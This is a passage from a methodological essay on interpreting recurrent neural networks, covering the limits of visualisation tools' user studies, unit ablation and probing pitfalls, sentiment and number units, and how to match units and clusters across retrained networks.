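Every range overlaps with every other, except those of the LSTM and the GRU with dense layers. The paper doesn't report how many runs the spreads come from, or whether they are standard deviations. If they are, and the errors are roughly normally distributed, a newly trained GRU would beat a newly trained plain network about 81% of the time and lose to a newly trained GRU with dense layers about 55% of the time. About five runs of each design would then be enough to put the average difference between the GRU and the plain network two standard errors above zero.

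So the GRU was probably better than the plain network. The proposed explanation was that it retains more of the earlier input. Shen and colleagues plotted the gradients for PM2.5 measured 100 km to the northeast, and only the GRU was noticeably sensitive to the first three hours of the sequence, about a day earlier. They point out that pollution and weather follow a daily cycle, so readings from 24 hours earlier should be relevant.

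This comparison doesn't involve unit clusters. The paper describes clusters for only one finished model, the GRU with dense layers, so there is no published comparison of unit clusters between the five designs. The plot also covers only one feature, and a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. A model can be sensitive to old readings even if they don't improve its forecasts. To find out whether they do, one could replace the first few hours of readings with average values and see how much each model's error grows.

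The sensitivity could come from the daily cycle, but it could also come from the start of the sequence, where inputs might have an unusual influence because the hidden state is still close to its starting value. Training the GRU on 30-hour sequences would help to separate the two explanations. The sensitivity should stay at around 24 hours before the forecast if the model uses the daily cycle, but move to 30 hours before if it comes from the start of the sequence.

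The domain experts wanted to know whether air pollution forecasts need models as complex as recurrent networks, and the plot was meant to answer this. Comparing two recurrent networks can't answer it without also comparing them to a simpler model, such as a linear regression on the last few hours, and the table of errors doesn't include one.

### What the interviews and visitor numbers show

Ming and colleagues also interviewed four people: two machine learning researchers and two graduate students who knew both machine learning and visualisation. The interviewers explained the tool with a guided tour and the case study on language models. The interviewees then explored the two sentiment GRUs and guessed which performed better. All four chose the retrained model and said that it captured more of the obviously negative words.

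Four people guessing independently would have a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of all being right, slightly above the 5% limit that researchers often use. More importantly, all four judged the same pair of models, so everyone who read the display in the obvious way would give the same answer, whether or not it was right. Their answers suggest that people can agree on how to read this pair, but give little evidence about whether richer word clouds usually belong to better models.

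The interviewees had also just seen how the developers interpret the display, which is fair as training but can pass on mistakes. One researcher, who knew the field well, at first mistook the memory chips for layers of the network. Soon afterwards, the same researcher found that the comparison of the plain network and the LSTM revealed the LSTM's long-term memory intuitively and convincingly. That comparison set a hidden state beside a cell state, and it didn't support the conclusion.

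Shen and colleagues worked with two air-quality researchers for a year but report no interviews with outside users. LSTMVis reached the most people outside its own project. Strobelt and colleagues put it online in June 2016 and counted about 5,600 visitors in the first seven days. After 300 days, the page had about 19,500 views, around 400 programmers had marked the code as a favourite, and more than 95 had copied it. Two other groups had used the tool in published work, one on business processes and one on privacy policies.

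However, only 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the data sets from the explanatory video. The figures show that people were interested in the tool, but they do not measure whether people drew correct conclusions from it, and they include nothing about comparing models. Strobelt and colleagues made model comparison one of their goals for LSTMVis, but none of their worked use cases compares two models.

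This kind of evidence is normal for visual tools. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on such tools, including those on LSTMVis and RNNVis. Many relied on the same small group of experts for both design and evaluation, and in three papers the authors were expert participants. Although 27 papers described at least one action taken because of the tool, only 19 described or measured its effect on the model or the work around it. The RNNVis paper reports the sentiment GRU's accuracy before and after retraining, which puts it ahead of most of the sample in this respect.

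Small expert reviews are still common, though an expert can find a display clear and useful without being able to answer the question it was built for. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for labelling the features of neural networks, relied on feedback from three experts about matters such as ease of use. Participants in *XALIGN* (2026), one of whom worked with weather data, agreed that the tool showed which features were important but said it was harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction.

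Most papers on explaining AI don't involve users. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with relevant keywords. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The search could miss studies that used other terms, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

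### What controlled studies add

The most relevant recent experiment compares image models by how well people understand their internal features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) started with a task from earlier research. Participants saw some images that strongly activated a unit and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found 83% correct answers for the model ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand.

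Colin and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the unit. People should then have been right half of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still see what the unit didn't respond to, which let them rule out some wrong answers.

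After subtracting these baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher than ResNet-50, with 26.4 points against 23. But this reversal depends on how we correct the scores. People gained 57.5% of the 40 points available above the baseline for ResNet-50, and 56.9% of the 46.4 points available for ViT-B/32, so by this measure the models are almost tied. The experiment therefore shows that the raw scores can't rank the two models, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand. RNNVis has no such baseline, so we don't know how often people would pick the better GRU if they saw only the number of words in each cloud, or clouds filled with words at random.

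In their main study, Colin and colleagues removed the two-way choice. Participants looked at examples of a feature and then either clicked where it would appear in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered six models and about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Accuracy in the clicking task ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance. DINOv2 had the lowest accuracy, yet people described its features with the most confidence, at 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for the most accurate model. If confidence is this poor a guide, an expert's statement that a display is clear or convincing is weak evidence that the expert understood the model.

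These participants were members of the public looking at images, so experts looking at recurrent networks might do better. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study of 36 people with different backgrounds, which tested a system that builds machine learning models automatically. Only the machine learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process. But in another study in the review, with more than 1,500 participants, people who saw explanations were more likely to accept an AI's decisions, including the wrong ones.

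Controls matter for testing the method as well as the expert who uses it. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes a technique for finding meaningful properties in a language model's representations. The technique scored highly even when the researchers gave it random or corrupted features, so an expert who relied on the score would have found meaning in noise. The equivalent check for RNNVis would be to draw the display for a network with random weights and ask experts to describe what its clusters had learned.

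### What a proper test would need

Such a test would use many pairs of models, because the question is whether the display generally leads to the right judgement. Even one expert judging 20 pairs would tell us more about this than four experts judging a single pair. Someone guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. Several experts would still be needed to show how much the results depend on the person.

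The researchers must know the right answer for every pair of models, and it shouldn't always be the one the display suggests. They could plant faults by training some models on unbalanced data, others with wrong labels, and others without sentences that contain "not". Other pairs should have no planted fault, so that the researchers can also count false alarms. If the experts have to say what is wrong, and not only which model is better, they can't rely on an impression that one display looks richer.

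Experts who test a tool should not have helped to build it. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) used two outside experts, who answered questions such as which class the model misclassified most often. Their answers can be marked right or wrong, but two people are too few to estimate an error rate. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts, who answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. Its comparison of two kinds of model is less reliable because everyone saw them in the same order, so practice could have affected the results. To avoid this, half of the participants should start with one model or tool and half with the other.

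A study needs a control group to show what the display contributes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 174 people predicted which of two images would activate a unit, with a control group that saw no picture of what the unit responds to. For RNNVis, a fair control group would get the information that any developer already has, such as the number of reviews with each label and the accuracy for each class. In the sentiment case, that group would probably have found the imbalance sooner than the people who had the clusters.

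The researchers could also have asked experts to predict what a model would do before showing them the result. A study in *VITAL* (2025) asked people how covering part of an image would change a unit's activity. With text, the researchers could have replaced a word and asked which of two models would change its prediction more. This would have been a good test of the claim about the LSTM's memory, because experts would have had to commit to an answer about the effect of distant words.

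The researchers can easily make another pair by taking a single trained network, shuffling its units, reversing the signs of half of them, and adjusting the weights so that its predictions stay the same. RNNVis might well draw the original and the altered version differently, because its clusters can depend on the signs. An expert who then found a difference in ability between the two would be mistaken.

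## Does the model depend on the units that look meaningful?

When a group of units reacts to prepositions, the display shows only that the units' values vary with that property, though an expert may conclude that the model uses the units to handle prepositions. To test the stronger claim that someone could work out the property from the values, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the values. Even if the probe succeeds, the model may not use the information.

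A unit can respond strongly to a word and still have little effect on the model's predictions. Suppose the two-unit network had a third unit that receives A with a weight of 2 and nothing from the other units. Its value is tanh(2) = 0.96 when the network has just read A, and 0 when it has just read B. A probe could identify the last word from this unit without error, and RNNVis would show a strong response to A. Suppose also that the unit's weights to the other units are zero and its weight to the score of A is 0.01. After the first A, the unit raises the probability of another A only from 0.743 to 0.745, whereas setting unit 1 to zero at the same step would lower that probability to 0.39.

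Training doesn't necessarily remove a unit that looks meaningful but has almost no influence on the output, because such a unit does very little harm. The formula that Ming and colleagues start from multiplies each change by the unit's output weight, so it would give this unit a small value, but their expected response leaves the weight out. Checking the output weights helps only partly, because a unit can also affect the output through other units.

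### Disabling a unit and what can go wrong

In an ablation, the researcher runs the trained model with a unit's value fixed, usually at zero, and measures how much the error grows. This tests whether the model depends on the unit. A related experiment sets the unit to a chosen value, such as one that normally accompanies positive reviews, and checks whether the output changes to match. This tests whether the unit can control the output, which may be true even if ablating the unit barely increases the error.

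The effect of fixing a unit depends on the value chosen. Suppose a unit stays between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout a text and has a weight of 2 to some word's score. The unit conveys almost nothing about the text, but setting it to zero lowers the score by about 1.6 at every step, which divides the exponentiated score by about five. This damage occurs because the unit never took the value zero in training. Fixing the unit at its average of 0.8 would change the score by at most 0.2.

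*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that replacing units' values with their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks that classify images. Units in those networks can't go below zero, so zero is probably a common value for them. There isn't the same reason to expect zero to be common in an LSTM, but the average may be a rare value too. A quotation unit that is at 0.8 inside quotations and 0 outside them may have an average of 0.2, which it almost never takes. Researchers can instead copy in the unit's value from another passage, although this may not fit the values of the other units.

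Other units can compensate for a disabled unit and hide the model's dependence on it. Suppose two units each add 2 to the score of the correct verb, and only one other verb is possible. Disabling either unit leaves an advantage of 2, so the model still scores the correct verb higher and its accuracy doesn't change. Disabling both reduces it to guessing. Disabling one lowers the probability of the correct verb from 0.98 to 0.88, so measuring the loss detects some of the effect that accuracy misses.

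The test text can also hide a dependence if it contains few of the words for which the unit matters. If a unit matters for one word in 500, and disabling it raises the loss on those words by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.002, which would raise a perplexity of 100 to 100.2.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. The model learned to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character, and received no sentiment labels. The researchers then fed it labelled reviews, took the tanh of the cell state at the end of each review, and trained a classifier on these values.

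One unit's final values for film reviews from IMDB fell into two clearly separated groups, and a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. This doesn't follow, because the other units could hold copies of the same information, and adding them would then improve the classifier just as little.

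Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, therefore retrained the classifier without the sentiment unit. Here are the accuracies on four sets of reviews: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR), customer reviews (CR) and IMDB.

| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
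| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the unit even hindered the classifier on SST, but the difference there is one sentence in about 900. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. The sentiment unit is still unusually informative, since it nearly matches a hundred others, but the model clearly holds plenty of information about sentiment in other units.

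These results show what a classifier can decode. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs only after the language model had read each review with the unit intact. The unit had already influenced the other units, so some of the information in them may have come from it. The retrained classifier could also learn to use other units in its place, which a language model with fixed weights can't do.

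Radford and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model uses the sentiment unit when they fixed it at +1 or −1 while the model generated text. The samples they show mostly have the corresponding sentiment, though some of the negative ones include positive sentences. So the sentiment unit, unlike the third unit in the toy network, influences the output. We still don't know how much the model depends on it for ordinary reviews, where its value varies instead of staying at one extreme. One could test this by holding the unit at its average value while the model processes reviews, and measuring how much worse it predicts words such as "great" and "terrible".

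The label "sentiment" also needs some care, because the final state reflects the sentiment of the latest words much more than that of the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for the longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30%. When the classifier received the average state over the text instead of the final state, its accuracy on the altered SST sentences was 89.13%.

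Later language models may have no single unit of this kind. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a range of large models represent sentiment mostly along one direction, a weighted combination of units, and that intervening on this direction affects the output. A search through single units could miss this direction.

### Number units

Visual tools show a unit's activity, and the user has to guess its function. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated units first and examined their activity afterwards. They tested subject–verb agreement in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which another group had trained on Wikipedia. After "the boy near the cars", the model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural.

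The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Only two units consistently reduced accuracy to around chance (50%) when the nouns differed in number. Each condition in this table contains 600 sentences, and a dash means a reduction of less than 10%.

| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
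| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Unit 776 mattered for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Setting either unit to zero did little harm when the verb directly followed its subject, whereas we would expect more general damage if zero were simply a disruptive value. The results also depended on the test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, disabling unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but the effect of disabling unit 988 stayed below the 10% threshold, so a researcher who used only that set might have overlooked the singular unit.

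The activity of the two units fits these results. When the model reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and the cell stores a strongly negative value. The gate then largely closes, and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, so the second noun hardly affects the cell. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Unlike the third unit in the toy network, both units also have output weights of opposite sign for singular and plural verbs.

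No single ablation had much effect on the easy sentences, because other units compensated. Lakretz and colleagues found ten units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Disabling all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than disabling random groups of ten. These units are enough to predict the right verb form when the verb comes soon after its subject, but after "the boy near the cars" they favour a plural verb instead of a singular one.

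To learn what controls the gates of the number units, the researchers trained a probe to predict how deeply each word is nested in the grammatical structure of its sentence. They then selected the few units with exceptionally large weights in the probe. Disabling these "syntax units" together did more damage than disabling random groups of the same size, based on a comparison with 1,000 such groups. The difference was clear for singular subjects followed by a plural noun (p < 0.001) but borderline for the reverse case (p = 0.052).

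Only one syntax unit, number 1150, had an activity pattern that was easy to interpret. Its value rises between the subject and the verb and drops abruptly afterwards. It has very large positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and very large negative weights to their input gates, so a high value makes them keep the stored number and ignore new nouns. Its output weights don't separate singular from plural verbs, so someone who checked only those would have dismissed it. The evidence for its role comes from its activity and weights, since it wasn't among the units whose removal alone reduced the model to guessing.

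### Do selective units matter more than others?

The number units were both selective and important, but that combination may not be typical. Morcos and colleagues measured it for all the units of several image classifiers. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

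Morcos and colleagues then disabled the units one at a time. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from disabling it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so disabling the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for a larger set of photographs, they again found that selective units mattered no more than others.

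None of these networks is recurrent. The study also measured selectivity for the classes that the networks had to distinguish, not for features such as quotation marks, and the researchers say their results may not carry over to such features. The evidence on language is mixed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work by Dalvi and colleagues in which units mattered more if they were more selective for linguistic features. Hasani and colleagues ablated LSTM cells and found a link between response strength and importance in some networks but not in others.

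Part of the dispute comes from measuring overall performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that single units in image classifiers could be important for particular classes. These units were more specialised than random combinations of units, although their advantage for overall accuracy was small. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), gains on some classes can offset losses on others, leaving total accuracy unchanged. The class that loses accuracy is not always the one the unit is selective for. Unit 988 would also have looked unimportant in a test that averaged over all kinds of sentence.

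Ablation can't show whether a network has to develop selective units, because it starts with a trained network. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that the networks didn't need selective units and sometimes performed better with less selectivity. A network that has learned such units may still depend on them.

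### Ranking units with a probe

A probe gives each unit a weight, but the units with the largest weights may not be the ones the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this with two multilingual transformers. They used three methods to rank the 768 units of a layer by their importance for properties such as tense or gender. Two of the methods used probes, and the third compared each unit's average value between labels, such as past-tense and present-tense words.

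A ranking of units can seem good only because its probe is good. In some cases, one probe predicted the property better from randomly ranked units, or even from a reversed ranking, than another probe did from the units it ranked highest. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the units in the running model and checked whether the predicted word changed in the right way. Changing the units for tense, for instance, should turn "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared".

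Setting units to zero was a poor test of whether the model depended on them, because in one of the early layers about 400 units could usually be set to zero without affecting the output. The researchers then shifted the units' values towards the average for the other label. In an experiment on Spanish gender, shifting the top 50 units from the simple ranking changed the gender and kept the word's dictionary form in 37% of cases, while setting the same units to zero never did this.

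The simple ranking usually worked best in these interventions, even though probes generally predicted the properties better from the units the other two methods selected. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information in a representation and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same.

The comparison favours the simple ranking, though. For a property with two labels, the ranking orders units by the difference between a unit's average activations for the two labels. The intervention shifts each unit in proportion to this difference, so the top units receive the largest shifts. The highest-ranked unit moves by eight times its difference, which could easily take it beyond its normal range. Shifting every selected unit by the same number of its own standard deviations would be fairer.

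### Interventions on the Sokoban network

The recurrent network that plays Sokoban shows how far decoding and use can diverge. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes to predict the direction in which a box, or the player, would later leave each square. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its state just enough to raise the probe's output to a target $\alpha$. If $h$ is the state and $p$ contains the probe's weights, the new state is

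$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

With $h = (1, 0)$, $p = (1, 2)$ and a target of $\alpha = 3$, the probe's output is 1 and has to rise by 2. The new state is (1.4, 0.8), which gives an output of 3. The researchers had to tune the target, because low values often had no effect and high ones could make the player move at random.

In their 2025 study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels they had labelled by hand instead of using probes. The table compares the two approaches. F1 is a score out of 100 for the probe's predictions, and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. The other columns give the share of cases in which the intervention changed the player's action as intended. In the best case, any of the alternative directions counts as a success.

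| Direction of | Probe's F1 | Edit through the probe, average | Edit through the probe, best case | Edit of labelled channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| The player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The probe for the player's direction predicted fairly well but hardly affected what the player did. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes have a weaker effect because they give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Even the labelled channels for the player worked only about half the time, probably because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one.

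The researchers also ran an ablation designed to erase what a channel had stored without giving it an unfamiliar value. They set the channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current board and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 channels that represent routes reduced the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen route channels and still found a reduction of 41.3%.

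The other channels can still be important even if ablating them causes only a small reduction. Four of them pass the next move to the output, and editing these changed the player's action in 99.7% of cases. The network can recompute their values at every step, so it loses little when the ablation erases the past ones. The ablation therefore measures how much the network needs a channel's memory, while the edits measure how much the channel's current value affects the action.

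RNNVis records the cell state of an LSTM, but the cell state isn't always the vector that matters most. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the whole cell state with its average at the start of every move, their network solved 21% fewer puzzles. After the same change to the hidden state, it solved none. Their network differs from an ordinary LSTM in several ways, so this may not hold for text models.

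### Disabling a whole cluster

Neither Ming and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report disabling the unit clusters that their tools display. Neuroscientists have done this with clusters in networks trained on several tasks, and the same approach would work here. A researcher could take the RNNVis cluster most strongly linked to prepositions and replace its units' values with values from other passages. If the model uses the cluster for prepositions, the model's loss should rise mainly on the words that follow them. The loss should also rise more than when the researcher does the same to random groups with the same number of units and similar activity, and the effect should appear in text that wasn't used to form the clusters.

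If disabling a cluster had no effect, other clusters might be compensating for it. This is a particular risk if RNNVis separates similar units by sign, as it may have done in the first sentiment model. Disabling either of that model's two clusters could then leave many equivalent units active, so the researcher would also have to disable both together.

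## Do the same units and clusters appear when a network is trained again?

After Ming and colleagues balanced their restaurant reviews and retrained the GRU, its word clouds contained more strongly negative words. But training also depends on chance, so retraining on the old data might have changed the clouds somewhat too. Training one model on each dataset isn't enough to separate these causes. We can attribute a difference between two models to their designs or data only if it is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

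### The retraining baseline

Two runs of the same model usually differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the training examples. To measure the effect of these differences, a researcher first chooses a measure of difference between networks, such as the share of units in one that have no counterpart in the other. The researcher then trains several copies of each model with different random seeds, records their activations on the same text, and calculates the measure for every pair of networks. Five copies each of models A and B give 10 pairs within A, 10 within B, and 25 that mix the two. If the mixed pairs differ no more than the pairs within each model, the comparison is no evidence that A and B have learned different things.

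The 25 mixed pairs aren't independent, because each network appears in five of them. A permutation test allows for this by shuffling the labels A and B among the ten networks and checking how often a random division separates the networks at least as well as the true one. There are 126 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.8%. With four copies of each model it is 2.9%, and with three it is 10%, so three copies are too few to reach the usual 5% threshold, however different the models are.

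The clustering also adds some randomness. Repeating it on a single recording shows how much the clusters vary when the network hasn't changed.

Training the extra copies can take a lot of computation, but some researchers already have them. Shen and colleagues report a spread for the error of each design, so they presumably trained each one several times. They could have compared the unit clusters of those copies with little more than extra recordings.

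### Matching units by correlation

To measure differences between units, we need to know which unit of one network corresponds to which unit of the other. Both networks read the same text, and the researcher correlates every unit of A with every unit of B:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(a_{t,i}-\bar a_i)(b_{t,j}-\bar b_j)}{\sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(b_j)}.$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the value of unit $i$ of A at step $t$, $b_{t,j}$ is the value of unit $j$ of B at the same step, bars denote averages, and $\sigma$ denotes a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale, which were a problem when the RNNVis expert compared a plain network with an LSTM. The researcher ignores the sign of the correlation because a unit's sign is arbitrary.

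Here are the correlations for two networks with three units each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The simplest rule pairs each unit of A with its best match in B. A1 and A2 both go to B1, and A3 goes to B2, for an average correlation of 0.8. If we had kept the signs of the correlations, the best match for A3 would have been B3, at only 0.2. Starting from B instead lowers the average to 0.6, because B1 matches A1 and B2 matches A3, but B3 has a correlation of only 0.2 with its best match.

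A one-to-one assignment uses every unit exactly once and makes the total as large as possible. Of the six possible assignments, the best pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3, and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.7 and an average of 0.57. A2 now has a partner with a correlation of 0.1, even though B contains a unit that behaves much like it. The best match is therefore better for finding out whether B has any unit like A2, while the one-to-one assignment also reveals that A uses two units where B uses one. (For larger networks, standard algorithms find the best assignment without trying them all.)

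When a unit is compared with hundreds of candidates, some will match it well by chance. If the recording contains only as much information as 100 independent steps, the best of 600 unrelated units will typically have a correlation of about 0.32. Longer recordings solve this problem, but they don't remove similarities that come from the input. Two untrained networks may both have units that react to a common word like "the", because the word reaches every unit through its input weights. Matching a trained network to an untrained one shows how high the correlations get without learning.

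### Comparing clusters of words

Words and weather features, unlike units, have the same names in every model, so we can compare two models' word clusters directly with the adjusted Rand index. The index is based on whether both models put each pair of words in the same cluster.

Suppose model A groups "with", "for" and "by" together, and "would", "could" and "should" together. Model B puts "by" with the modal verbs instead. Six words form $n = 15$ pairs. A puts $n_A = 6$ of them in the same cluster, B puts $n_B = 7$ in the same cluster, and $n_{AB} = 4$ pairs are together in both. If we shuffled the words but kept the cluster sizes, the expected number would be $E = n_A n_B / n = 2.8$. The index is

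$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{AB} - E}{\tfrac12(n_A + n_B) - E} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} = 0.32.$$

Identical clusterings score 1, and random ones score about 0 on average. The adjustment for chance matters because most pairs of words are in different clusters whatever the models have learned. Two random divisions of the vocabulary into ten equal clusters would agree on about 82% of pairs.

Shen and colleagues saw the cluster of pressure and dew-point features split, and this index could have tested whether the split was more than chance. If it was, the clusters at epochs 5 and 40 should agree less than the clusters from two separate runs at epoch 40. Correlated features such as PM2.5 and PM10 may share a cluster in any network, so a high index between runs wouldn't prove that the runs had learned the same thing. An untrained network is again a useful control.

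### Four image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, developed this way of matching units for image recognition. They trained four networks of the same design on the same photographs from different random starts. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then correlated the units of one network with those of another. (A unit here is a channel, which applies one filter across the whole image.)

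This table shows how many units in the first network had no match in the second with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Units without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different units. The best matches were almost perfect, but many units, particularly in the later layers, had no close counterpart. For units with weaker matches, the one-to-one assignment often gave a much worse partner than the best match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, leaving the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

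When a unit has no match, the other network may still hold the same information spread over several units. If one unit of A is the sum of four unrelated, equally variable units of B, its correlation with each of them is only 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of as few units of the other network as possible. This took 4.7 units on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, which suggests that small groups of units can carry similar information in both networks even if no single unit does. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without a limit on the number of units, and the researchers did not fully understand why. Those layers may have held different information, or the prediction method may have been too weak.

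### Translation models

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to 18 recurrent networks, each with two LSTM layers of 500 units. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, three per language, and the other three learned to reproduce the English sentence. The three models for each language were trained on different parts of the data, so their differences reflect both the data and chance.

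The researchers expected units shared by several models to be important. For each unit in the top layer of the encoder, they found the most correlated unit in each of the other models. MaxCorr is the highest of these correlations, and MinCorr is the lowest. If a unit's best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.2. MinCorr is more relevant here because it is high only when a unit has a close match in every other model.

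In an English–Spanish model, setting the top 50 units to zero lowered the BLEU translation score by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only 2 to 3. The pattern was similar for both rankings and in other language pairs. This supports the idea that shared units matter more. However, the researchers changed the units only after the encoder had read the whole sentence, so the result doesn't show what the units contribute during reading. Units that vary a lot may also be easier to match and cause more damage when fixed at zero, so it would help to compare the result with a ranking by variance.

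The most widely shared units had fairly simple roles. The same three units were at the top of both rankings. Two tracked a word's position in the sentence, which explained 92% and 88% of their variance. The third tracked the identity of the word the encoder had just read, which explained 94% of its variance.

Bau and colleagues also searched each translation model for a unit that could identify words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets, similar to the quotation cell Karpathy and colleagues had found. In 13 of the 15 models, the best unit had an F1 score (from 0 to 1) between 0.54 and 0.76, well above the second-best unit in the same model. In the other two, one French and one Arabic, the best unit scored only 0.37 or 0.38, and the second-best scored almost as high. The remaining French and Arabic models did have a clear parentheses unit. Training usually produces such a unit,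 but not always, so its absence from one model is weak evidence about the effect of the language or the model's design.

The same caution applies to a unit that tracked verb tense in an Arabic model. Here are the correlations of its closest counterparts in the other models.

| Models | Correlations | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (the other two) | 0.66, 0.57 | 0.62 |
| French | −0.69, −0.58, −0.48 | 0.58 |
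| Russian | −0.50, −0.39, −0.29 | 0.39 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Chinese | −0.51, −0.30, −0.18 | 0.33 |
| English (copying) | −0.33, −0.19, −0.03 | 0.18 |

Bau and colleagues found somewhat lower correlations for Chinese and suggested that this was because Chinese doesn't mark tense explicitly. But the correlations were only slightly higher for Spanish, which does mark tense. Correlations between models of the same language pair ranged from 0.22 to 0.56, so the small difference between the languages could easily be due to chance. The contrast with the copying models is stronger, but even there the ranges overlap.

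The researchers then changed tense units in the English–Spanish model. Changing a single unit turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. They needed five units to change number or gender, and the best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender. They had selected these units by how well they predicted the property in the translation, not by their correlation with other models. The experiment shows that some single units can control the output, but it doesn't test whether matching units across models finds them.

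### Clusters in networks that learn many tasks

The clearest evidence on whole clusters comes from neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two signals. An extra input specified which task to perform. For each unit and task, the researchers calculated the task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies between stimuli. A unit with the same activity for every stimulus has a task variance of zero, even if that activity is high.

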